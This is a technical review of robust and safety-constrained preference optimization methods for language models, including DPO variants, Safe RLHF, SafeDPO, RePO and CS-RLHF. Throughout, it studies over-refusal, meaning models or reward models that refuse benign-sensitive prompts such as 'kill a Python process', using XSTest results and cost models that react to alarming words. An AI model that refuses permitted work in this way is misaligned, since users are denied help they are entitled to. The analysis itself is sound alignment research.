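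The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(P/P_0)$ under $P$, so it grows with the factor by which the adversary multiplies a pair's probability. It is infinite if $P$ includes a pair that $P_0$ does not, so the adversary can only reweight existing pairs. For a given increase in average loss, the divergence is smallest when the adversary spreads the extra weight over many high-loss pairs instead of concentrating it on one.

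Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it travels, so the adversary can edit the pairs themselves. Changing "kill" to "stop" in the Python question would add little distance, while turning it into a question about baking would add a lot. Methods that use this distance can therefore prepare a model for prompts missing from the training data.

The same flexibility carries a risk for refusals. Many measures of text distance would place "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" close together. If the adversary can move the second question toward the first while a refusal remains the preferred response, training will penalize the model for telling them apart.

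### Methods that raise the weight of high-loss pairs

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation distance. Their version of DPO does the reweighting inside each minibatch, the small random sample of pairs that one training step uses:

1. Draw a minibatch of $n$ pairs and compute the DPO loss of each. Every pair starts with weight $1/n$.
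2. Among all weightings within total variation distance $\rho$ of equal weights, find the one with the highest weighted loss.
3. Update the model to reduce that weighted loss.

With 16 pairs and a radius of 0.2, the adversary can move the weight of 3.2 pairs. The three pairs with the lowest losses drop out of the update, and the fourth-lowest keeps 80% of its weight. The weight of the highest-loss pair rises from 0.0625 to 0.2625.

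Working within minibatches makes the second step easy, but it weakens the protection for rare prompts. In the invented training set, where benign-sensitive prompts make up 1% of the pairs, only about 15% of batches of 16 would contain one. Even if such a pair always had the highest loss in its batch, these prompts would get only about 4% of the total weight, whereas an adversary with access to the whole dataset could give them 21%. Mandal and colleagues prove that the error from using minibatches of size $n$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so the guarantee needs large batches. They used 16 pairs per processor when training reward models and 8 when training with DPO.

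Xu and colleagues propose one algorithm for each of the other two distances. KLDPO, the KL version, gives pair $i$ a weight that grows exponentially with its loss:

$$w_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\tau).$$

The temperature $\tau$ serves as a proxy for the radius, with a lower temperature corresponding to a larger uncertainty set. GR-DPO also uses an exponential of the loss, but it weights groups and accumulates those weights over time, whereas KLDPO recomputes each pair's weight at every step.

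WDPO, the Wasserstein version, does not reweight the pairs. Finding the worst possible edit of every pair would be too expensive, so it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho_0 \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \nabla_{z_i} \ell_i \big\rVert^2}.$$

Here $z_i$ is a numerical representation of pair $i$, and the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if the adversary changed $z_i$ slightly. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its training examples. The theory behind the penalty assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows, so it covers small edits but not a large change in what users ask.

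To test the methods, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear. They then evaluated it on preferences that shifted gradually toward anger. DPO did best when the evaluation preferences matched the training data and got much worse as they diverged from it, while both robust methods stayed stable.

Their tests on larger models used general benchmarks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences from an automated reward model. KLDPO scored 75% on an instruction-following test and 22% on hard mathematics problems, while DPO scored 62% and 3%. The DPO baseline looks weak, because Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different preference data, and it scored 75.4% and 19.5% on the same benchmarks. In their own comparison on a 1B-parameter model, WDPO averaged 28.0% over six benchmarks and DPO averaged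 28.3%.

The protection also comes with a weaker statistical guarantee. For log-linear policies, the bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ under either robust method and $n^{-1/2}$ under DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data under the robust methods, compared with four times as much under DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would give a faster rate.

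### Dr. DPO and unreliable pairs

A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, set out to protect DPO against pairs in which an annotator has swapped the better and the worse response. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimizes

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\exp(-\ell/\beta')\big],$$

where the developer chooses $\beta'$. Minimizing this expression gives each pair a weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell/\beta')$. That is the KLDPO weight with the sign reversed, so pairs with high losses now count for less.

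Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimizing against the worst case, but their formula selects the nearby distribution on which the model's loss is lowest. This still suits their purpose, because once a model has learned the right preference from most of the data, pairs with swapped labels are among those with the highest losses. In their illustration, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another, with a swapped label, has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta'$ at 0.1, Dr. DPO gives almost all the weight to the first pair.

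The difference matters for rare benign-sensitive prompts. The table applies the methods to the invented training set, on the assumption that all pairs in a group have the same loss and that each method sees the whole dataset:

| Prompt group | Mean loss | Weight under DPO | Total variation, $\rho=0.2$ | KLDPO, $\tau=0.2$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 90% | 79% | 77.9% | 85.8% |
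| Clearly harmful | 0.20 | 9% | 0% | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| Benign-sensitive | 0.90 | 1% | 21% | 17.4% | 0.05% |

Dr. DPO nearly removes the benign-sensitive group from training because that group's pairs, though correctly labelled, have losses above the starting value of 0.69, as pairs with swapped labels would. The total variation method takes weight from the pairs with the lowest losses, so the model stops training on clearly harmful prompts until their loss rises. KLDPO keeps some weight on those prompts at this temperature, but at 0.1, one of the settings Xu and colleagues used for a 1B-parameter model, it would give 81% of the weight to the benign-sensitive group and less than 1% to the clearly harmful group.

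Dr. DPO is milder at its recommended setting of $\beta'=1$. Let $p=e^{-\ell}$ be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. DPO's gradient already weights each pair by $1-p$, and Dr. DPO multiplies this by $p$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, where every pair starts, and falls as the model moves toward either response. If training makes the model worse on a benign-sensitive pair, that pair therefore loses influence when correction is most needed. In the invented dataset, the benign-sensitive group's share of the total gradient weight would fall from 2.3% under DPO to 1.3% under Dr. DPO.

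Dr. DPO works well against the problem it was built for, which is wrong preference labels in the training data. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues between people and AI assistants. They swapped a share of the training labels at random and measured how often the trained model favored the response annotators had preferred. With 40% of the labels swapped, DPO reached 55.2% and Dr. DPO 58.8%. With none swapped, the figures were 63.6% and 66.2%.

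They take the gain on the unaltered data as a sign that the original labels already contained errors. That is plausible, but average accuracy can't show whether the pairs that lost weight were mislabelled or merely unusual. Average accuracy could also rise if a method sacrificed a small group of difficult, correctly labelled pairs to fit the rest better.

### DPO-PRO and uncertain labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object to giving the adversary control over the whole data distribution. The adversary can then put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses, which slows the model's improvement on the data it will actually see. They also argue that developers control how prompts and responses are collected, whereas human judgement remains noisy however much data is collected. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only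 the labels.

It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. If eight out of ten annotators chose the first response, $q$ is 0.8. The adversary can replace $q$ with any probability $p$ that satisfies

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q).$$

In the worst case, the adversary moves $q$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ against the model's current preference, keeping it between 0 and 1. With $\rho=0.1$ and a model that favors the first response, $q=0.8$ becomes 0.67. DPO would widen the margin on this pair until the model's implied probability reached 0.8, but DPO-PRO would stop at 0.67. If only six out of ten annotators chose the first response, the adversary could push the probability below one half, so the best margin would be zero and the model would learn no preference from the pair.

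DPO-PRO could help with disputed prompts. If annotators disagree about whether a chemistry question deserves an answer, it keeps the model close to its original behavior instead of training it to be confident. But a model that originally refused the question would keep refusing it. The method also doesn't change how much each pair counts, so it would not help benign-sensitive prompts that are clearly labelled but rare. When $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, as with a single recorded choice, the adversary can't change it and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. A developer can get around this by replacing 1 with a slightly lower number, but this treats every label as equally uncertain.

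The results depend heavily on label noise. Kim and colleagues trained Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model on preferences with different amounts of added noise. An automated reward model compared its responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. At 60% noise, DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ won 24.1% of the comparisons, against 21.8% for DPO and 21.4% for Dr. DPO. But at that level most labels are wrong, so a method can gain simply by learning less from them. At 30% noise, Dr. DPO led with 29.1%, DPO won 28.2%, and the best DPO-PRO setting won 27.8%.

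In a second task, Llama 3 8B wrote formulas for deciding which mothers in an Indian health program should receive calls from health workers. DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons at 30% noise, and DPO won 45.0%. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Protection against bad labels can therefore lower the win rate when the labels are good.

### Safety scores at different radii

Mandal and colleagues provide more direct evidence about safety. They trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent:

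| RewardBench category | Standard training | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.5 | 97.1 | 87.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 45.0 | 42.5 | 33.5 |
| Safety | 81.0 | 80.9 | 71.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.8 | 71.4 | 52.1 |

At a radius of 0.2, reasoning improved by 4.6 points and safety did not change. Chat-Hard, which contains pairs of responses that are difficult to tell apart, fell by 2.5 points. This drop is surprising because the method gives more weight to pairs with high losses, which one would expect to help with difficult pairs.

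Every category was much worse at a radius of 0.4. But in a separate table of single runs, the Gemma model trained at this radius had safety scores close to the standard model's. The low averages may therefore come from a few runs that failed badly, which would make a large radius unreliable rather than harmful in every run.

The safety category includes prompts from XSTest, so the single-run results show the two refusal errors separately. On safe XSTest prompts, the reward model should score a helpful answer above a refusal. The Gemma model did so for 81.6% of them after standard training and 79.2% at a radius of 0.2, a difference of six prompts out of 250. Its accuracy on unsafe prompts barely changed, from 95.5% to 96.1%.

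A larger model, Mistral-7B, showed a clearer pattern:

| XSTest prompts | Standard training | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.4 | Radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, should answer | 90.4 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 73.6 |
| Unsafe, should refuse | 96.8 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

At the larger radii, the Mistral reward model scored refusals above helpful answers on many more safe prompts, with almost no change on unsafe ones. A language model trained on its rewards would probably refuse more benign-sensitive prompts. These are single runs, but they show how robustness to a large uncertainty set can increase false refusals with little change in harmful compliance.

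Robust DPO did better than the robust reward models. Mandal and colleagues tested it on HHH Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Gemma-2B scored 69.2% with standard DPO. With robust DPO, it scored between 68.5% and 69.3% at radii up to 0.6, 70.6% at 0.8, and 64.5% at 1.0, where almost all the weight in a batch goes to one pair. Mistral-7B gained more, rising from 75.5% with standard DPO to 80.6% at a radius of 0.4, then falling to 70.8% at 1.0.

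These averages combine refusals with other comparisons, but another single-run test measured refusals separately. It trained Gemma models with DPO on 20,000 pairs and checked which response each model assigned a higher probability. Compared with standard training, robust training with a radius of 1.0 raised accuracy from 72.8% to 77.6% on safe XSTest prompts and from 33.1% to 50.6% on unsafe ones. This is the best result for robust DPO on refusals, since errors fell on both types of prompt. But 50.6% is about what guessing would achieve, and a radius of 1.0 was the worst setting on HHH Alignment.

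### TPO: groups, prompts and labels together

Jian and Yang argue that named groups and uncertainty sets protect against different changes, and that a deployed model will face several of them at once. The mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and people's preferences about the same responses can all change. Their method, TPO, gives the adversary a separate budget for each.

For groups, the adversary can choose any mix within a set total variation distance of the training proportions. GR-DPO has no such limit and can put all the weight on one group. For prompts, the adversary can shift a prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, while the two responses stay the same. For labels, it can flip up to a fraction $\rho_S$ of them, which changes the loss on a pair to

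$$\ell + \rho_S \max(0,\; \beta h_\pi).$$

The added term penalizes large positive margins. The loss is lowest when $\beta h_\pi = \log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$, which is about 2.9 if 5% of the labels can flip. DPO would keep widening the margin past that point.

Each training step first nudges the prompt embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. The algorithm then computes the group losses on the altered prompts, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and pulls the weights back into the permitted range if necessary. Finally, it updates the model on the weighted loss.

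Combining the protections does not remove the need for data on rare groups. For log-linear policies, Jian and Yang prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most roughly proportional to $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. With 100 benign-sensitive pairs, the bound would be about three times as large as with 10,000, and adding ordinary prompts would not lower it.

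Their main experiment tested each part of the method separately. The training data consisted of short texts expressing emotions, which an algorithm had sorted into six clusters of similar examples. The clusters made up between 3% and 40% of the training pairs and equal shares of the test pairs. The table gives preference accuracy under this group shift for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, with the standard deviation over three runs for the worst group:

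| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.80 | 76.15 ± 0.92 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.65 | 77.06 ± 0.78 |
| WDPO | 82.72 | 78.90 ± 0.49 |
| TPO, groups only | 82.96 | 76.76 ± 1.40 |
| TPO, prompts only | 82.84 | 80.43 ± 2.12 |
| TPO, labels only | 82.77 | 77.98 ± 0.92 |
| Full TPO | 84.61 | 81.65 ± 0.62 |

Reweighting the groups improved the worst group's accuracy by 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. Altering the prompts produced most of the gain, even though the test changed only the mix of groups. This supports the idea that robustness within groups matters more than how the groups are weighted.

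The result did not hold on LLaMA-3.2-1B, where worst-group accuracy was 83.44% with DPO, 83.39% with group reweighting alone and 83.50% with full TPO. WDPO and Dr. DPO did worse than DPO, at 80.86% and 79.87%. Full TPO raised worst-group accuracy on two 3B-parameter models, by 3.9 points on Qwen and 6.2 on LLaMA, but Jian and Yang did not separate the effects of its parts on those models.

The experiment was also a hard test for group reweighting. The total variation distance between the training proportions and the equal test shares is 0.32, but the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. The smallest cluster, with 3% of the pairs, could therefore get at most 23% of the weight. Jian and Yang also chose the settings by average accuracy on data with the same uneven proportions as the training set, which gives little reason to select strong reweighting.

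Clusters of emotional texts are a poor guide to refusal groups because the experiment doesn't require the model to give opposite responses to similarly worded prompts. Small changes to a prompt's embedding would be harmless if they corresponded to synonyms, which the experiment tested in a separate condition. But a small change to the embedding of "How do I kill a Python process?" could blur the distinction between benign and harmful requests that the model needs to learn. Jian and Yang acknowledge that changes to embeddings may not capture all the ways real prompts vary.

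### How much protection a rare refusal group gets

Robustness without labels does promise something about groups that nobody has named. Suppose that the highest average loss within a total variation radius of $\rho$ is $L$, and that some group makes up a share $a$ of the training pairs. The adversary can raise that group's share to $a+\rho$. Losses are never negative, so the group's mean loss can't exceed

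$$\frac{L}{a+\rho}.$$

For a group with 1% of the pairs, and with $L=0.4$ and $\rho=0.2$, the limit on the group's average loss is about 1.9. An ordinary average loss of 0.4 over all pairs would only guarantee a limit of 40. The limit of 1.9 holds for every group of that size, including the biology questions that the developer overlooked.

A limit of 1.9 is far above the starting loss of 0.69, so training could make the model considerably worse on the group without exceeding the limit. A larger radius would tighten the limit, but some realistic shifts would require a very large one. Starting from the invented training mix, the radius must be 0.49 to cover a company where half the requests are benign-sensitive and half are ordinary, and 0.99 to cover one where every request is benign-sensitive. The reward models of Mandal and colleagues were already unreliable at 0.4. Their version of DPO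 tolerated larger radii on HHH Alignment, but its minibatches would rarely contain a prompt from such a small group.

A developer who names the benign-sensitive group can raise its weight directly, without preparing the model for every other shift of the same size. But the developer has to know about the group. Uncertainty sets therefore make most sense as protection against moderate, unforeseen changes, and they are a weak substitute for labels when the developer already knows which prompts the model wrongly refuses.

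These methods also can't distinguish a neglected pair from a mislabelled one. Suppose an annotator mistakenly prefers an answer to "How do I kill a person?" over a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse will have a high loss on this pair, and KLDPO will push it toward answering. Dr. DPO would largely ignore the mistake, but it would also largely ignore a correctly labelled Python question with the same loss. Averaging over a named group reduces the influence of a single bad label. Without groups, a developer could inspect the pairs with the highest losses and correct their labels by hand. This takes less work than labelling the whole dataset, but it brings back some of the human judgement these methods were meant to avoid.

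## The case for a safety constraint

Advocates of a safety constraint object to measuring harmful compliance and false refusals on the same scale, as worst-group training and uncertainty sets both do. A person who gets a false refusal can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but an answer that helps someone build a weapon can lead to injuries among people who never used the model. Advocates argue that no number of good answers to benign prompts makes up for that harm. In their view, a developer should first decide how much harm is acceptable and then make the model as helpful as possible within that limit.

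GR-DPO and a safety constraint can favor different models. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.40 on both clearly harmful and benign-sensitive prompts, while another has 0.10 on the harmful ones and 0.45 on the benign-sensitive ones. GR-DPO favors the first because its worst-group loss is lower. A developer who requires a loss below 0.20 on harmful prompts has to choose the second.

A limit can also be easier to interpret than a weight. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. A rule that the model may answer at most 1% of harmful requests is clear, although most of the methods below limit a learned score instead of this rate.

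The argument is weaker where a refusal can itself cause injury, for example when a parent asks whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine.

### Safe RLHF

Most work on safety constraints starts from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach that DPO simplifies. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, so they don't have to weigh one against the other in a single choice. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model $R(x,y)$, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model $C(x,y)$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

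Comparisons between responses determine only differences in cost, so they can't show where "safe" ends. Annotators therefore also label each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model treats $\sigma(C)$ as the probability of an unsafe label. A cost of zero means 50%, and any response with a cost of zero or less counts as safe. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

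The averages run over the training prompts and the responses that the current model writes to them. The threshold $d$ is often zero.

To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise $R - \lambda C$, still with the penalty for leaving the reference model, and the multiplier then changes according to

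$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Take $d=0$, $\eta=0.1$ and a multiplier of 1. If the average cost is 4, the multiplier rises to 1.4 and the model learns to be more cautious. If the average cost then falls to −3, the multiplier drops to 1.1. If it stays below the threshold for long enough, the multiplier reaches zero and the model trains for helpfulness alone. Like a group weight in GR-DPO, the multiplier follows the model's current errors, but it responds to a fixed limit and not to a comparison between groups.

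### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The multiplier keeps rising until the average cost falls below the threshold, and by then it may be higher than necessary. If so, the model becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cycle can repeat. The balance between false refusals and harmful compliance would then depend partly on when training stopped.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a simpler game. In its most basic version, one player chooses a number $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ simultaneously, $x$ becomes $x+\alpha y$ and $y$ becomes $y-\alpha x$. The squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ at every step, so the players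 spiral outward. The average of their positions over many steps can still approach the solution, but a developer deploys the final model. The convergence guarantee for GR-DPO is limited in the same way, because it applies to the average and not to the final model.

Their remedy is to calculate each update twice. The algorithm first predicts the next policy and the next multiplier. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real updates, using the predicted multiplier to update the policy and the predicted policy to update the multiplier. Using predicted values instead of current ones damps the cycle.

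Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the best one if training can set the probability of every response freely. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a region around the optimum, and the region's size depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. Both results assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

### Constrained DPO and SafeDPO

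Safe RLHF has to train two scoring models and then run reinforcement learning, so researchers looked for ways to impose the constraint through DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several such methods. Liu, Zheng and Sun proposed Constrained DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Their method keeps the multiplier but drops reinforcement learning, though it still needs reward and cost models to label its data. According to *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Constrained DPO scores each response by $R-\lambda C$ and relabels the preference pairs so that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

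For example, suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the scores are 2 and 1.5, so the more helpful response is preferred. With $\lambda=1$, they are 1 and 2, so the safer response is preferred. The preference switches when $\lambda$ passes two thirds. Constrained DPO therefore enforces its limit by changing which response the model should favor. Liu and colleagues report that it achieves much higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same constraint.

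SafeDPO also removes the reward and cost models. It needs only a helpfulness preference for each pair and a label for each response, $s=1$ if it is unsafe and $s=0$ if it is safe. If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l) - \Delta\,(s_l - s_w)\big)\Big],$$

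where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labels of the preferred and rejected responses after any swap. The safety margin $\Delta$ applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and it requires the model to separate them more widely. At the start of training, a margin of 2 raises the loss on such a pair from 0.69 to 2.13 and its weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.88.

Nguyen and colleagues show that this margin is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response. As the penalty grows without bound, the best policy approaches one that never gives an unsafe response. This is stricter than Safe RLHF's constraint, which limits only the average harmfulness of responses.

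SafeDPO treats benign-sensitive prompts as ordinary ones. An answer to the question about killing a Python process is safe, and so is a refusal, so the pair keeps its order and gets no extra margin. But if an annotator or classifier mislabelled the answer as unsafe because it contains the word "kill", SafeDPO would swap the pair and train the model to refuse.

### Lower bounds on secondary objectives

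Agnihotri and colleagues generalize the idea in their method, MOPO. The developer chooses a primary objective, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum $b_k$ for each secondary objective $k$, such as harmlessness. For each objective, MOPO uses the probability that an annotator would prefer the model's response to a comparison response. It maximizes this probability for the primary objective and requires it to be at least $b_k$ for each secondary objective. Each minimum has its own multiplier, which rises when the model falls below that minimum.

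Estimates from a limited dataset can make the model look safer than it is. MOPO therefore combines its constraint with an uncertainty set. It applies the minimum to the lowest value that a secondary objective could take if the distribution of responses shifted within a fixed KL divergence.

The way MOPO sets its minimums in practice undermines the case for a fixed limit. Developers rarely know what values of $b_k$ to choose, so MOPO periodically resets each minimum to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a model that scored 0.60 would next have to reach only 0.54. If it fell to that level, the next minimum would be 0.486. The minimum would then fall with the model's score instead of staying at a level chosen in advance.

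Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO with helpfulness as the primary objective and harmlessness as the secondary one. On OpenChat 3.5, a 7B-parameter model, its normalized scores were 0.43 for helpfulness and 0.41 for harmlessness. A version of DPO that uses a weighted sum of objectives scored 0.35 and 0.33, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 for both methods. On another model, Zephyr-7B, reinforcement learning for harmlessness alone raised harmlessness to 0.42 but lowered helpfulness to −0.79, while MOPO, with humor as an additional objective, scored 0.17 and 0.39 respectively. These scores come from automated reward models, so they don't measure how often the models refused.

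### Safety compensation

A limit on average cost can be met even if many responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" and give an example with two prompts. The response to the first has a cost of −10 and the response to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though the second response is unsafe.

The offset makes little sense given how the cost model defines its scores. A response with a cost of −5 already has a 0.7% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one with a cost of −10 has about a 0.005% chance. The second response is only slightly safer in absolute terms, but it offsets twice as much harm elsewhere.

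A constraint on average cost has the same averaging problem that motivated worst-group training. In the invented training set of 10,000 prompts, suppose the model answers all 900 harmful requests, with a cost of 10 each, and its responses to the other prompts have a cost of −2 each. The average cost is −0.92, so the model satisfies the constraint despite complying with every harmful request.

Compensation can also encourage false refusals. Suppose the cost model scores a helpful answer to the Python-process question at −2 and a refusal at −10. Both are safe, but with a multiplier of 1, Safe RLHF favors the refusal unless the answer's reward is at least 8 points higher. Refusing harmless questions can then offset unsafe answers to other prompts.

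### A penalty for each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues remove the offset with rectified policy optimization (RePO), which counts only costs above zero:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big].$$

In Peng and colleagues' example, the costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5. The average violation is 2.5, and it stays positive until the second response is safe. They prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero.

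Each training step has four parts:

1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm separates the safe responses from the unsafe ones.
3. It trains on the safe responses to raise reward alone. On the unsafe responses, it gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost reduction a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=3$, these are 25% and 75%.
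4. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average violation, up to a set maximum. Violations are never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls.

The third part should help with benign-sensitive prompts. Once an answer to the Python-process question counts as safe, a refusal's lower cost is no longer an advantage, and the choice between answering and refusing depends only on the reward model.

Peng and colleagues trained two models with RePO, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The table shows the change in the average helpfulness reward, the average cost, and the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 judged safe:

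| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
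| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF easily satisfied its constraint on average cost on Llama3.2-3B, with a cost of −6.92, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 9%. It also had higher rewards than Safe RLHF on both models, as expected if a rectified penalty discourages needless caution.

The cost model that judged whether responses were safe also guided the training, and GPT-4 rated far fewer of the responses safe than the cost model did. RePO also had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so some of its advantage may come from stronger overall pressure toward safety. The main results don't include a false-refusal rate, and refusals of rare prompts could increase even while the average reward rises.

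### The objection that per-response limits are brittle

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, choose to keep the constraint on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case limit over all possible responses, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\;0\big)$$

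with a fixed $\lambda$, so no multiplier can oscillate. They prove that a sufficiently large $\lambda$ keeps the best policy's violation below any chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance requires doubling $\lambda$. In their experiments, however, they chose a moderate value by trial, so the guarantee may be too loose to mean much for the models they trained.

CS-RLHF averages costs before removing negative values, whereas RePO removes them first. With costs of −10 and 5 and a threshold of zero, CS-RLHF would impose no penalty because the average is −2.5. Its cost model limits this problem by giving scores between 0 and 1, so a very safe response can't have a large negative cost. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score 0.5 or higher.

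RePO penalizes the average violation rather than the largest one, so the charge of brittleness doesn't quite fit. But penalizing each response makes training more sensitive to mistakes in the cost model. If the cost model wrongly scores a helpful Python answer at 5, RePO will make the model less likely to give that answer, however safe its other responses are. Under a limit on average cost, those safe responses could offset the mistaken score.

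Such mistakes may be common. Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words even in harmless responses. It gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to a response that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. They also criticize training the model on comparisons, because $k$ responses to a prompt produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. Training the model to rank one safe response below another can therefore move that response's score past the unsafe threshold. Their replacement learns only from safe and unsafe labels.

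They tested both cost models on XSTest. By human judgment, the Safe RLHF language model correctly answered 221 safe prompts and correctly refused 179 unsafe ones, but Safe RLHF's cost model counted only 18 correct answers and 14 correct refusals. Keywords are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the cost model also rejected most of the correct refusals. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a Safe RLHF cost model classified 90.6% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, so the two teams may have used different thresholds or scales.

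The human judgements also include false-refusal rates, which are rarely reported for constrained training. If the judgements cover all 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, CS-RLHF reduced false refusals from 11.6% to 10.0% and harmful compliance from 10.5% to 4.5%. The drop in false refusals amounts to only four prompts. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the results don't show which one helped.

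Pandit and colleagues' labelling rule could increase false refusals. They label a response as unsafe if it contains information that could assist misuse, whatever the user intends, so a correct answer to a benign question about pathogens or network security may count as a violation.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look for a middle course between limiting the average and limiting every response. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the model's responses do not exceed, so that $Q_\pi(0.9)$ is a high cost that only a tenth of responses surpass. RAD requires

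$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\;0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters most. A developer who mainly fears rare but severe harm can put all the weight on the highest costs.

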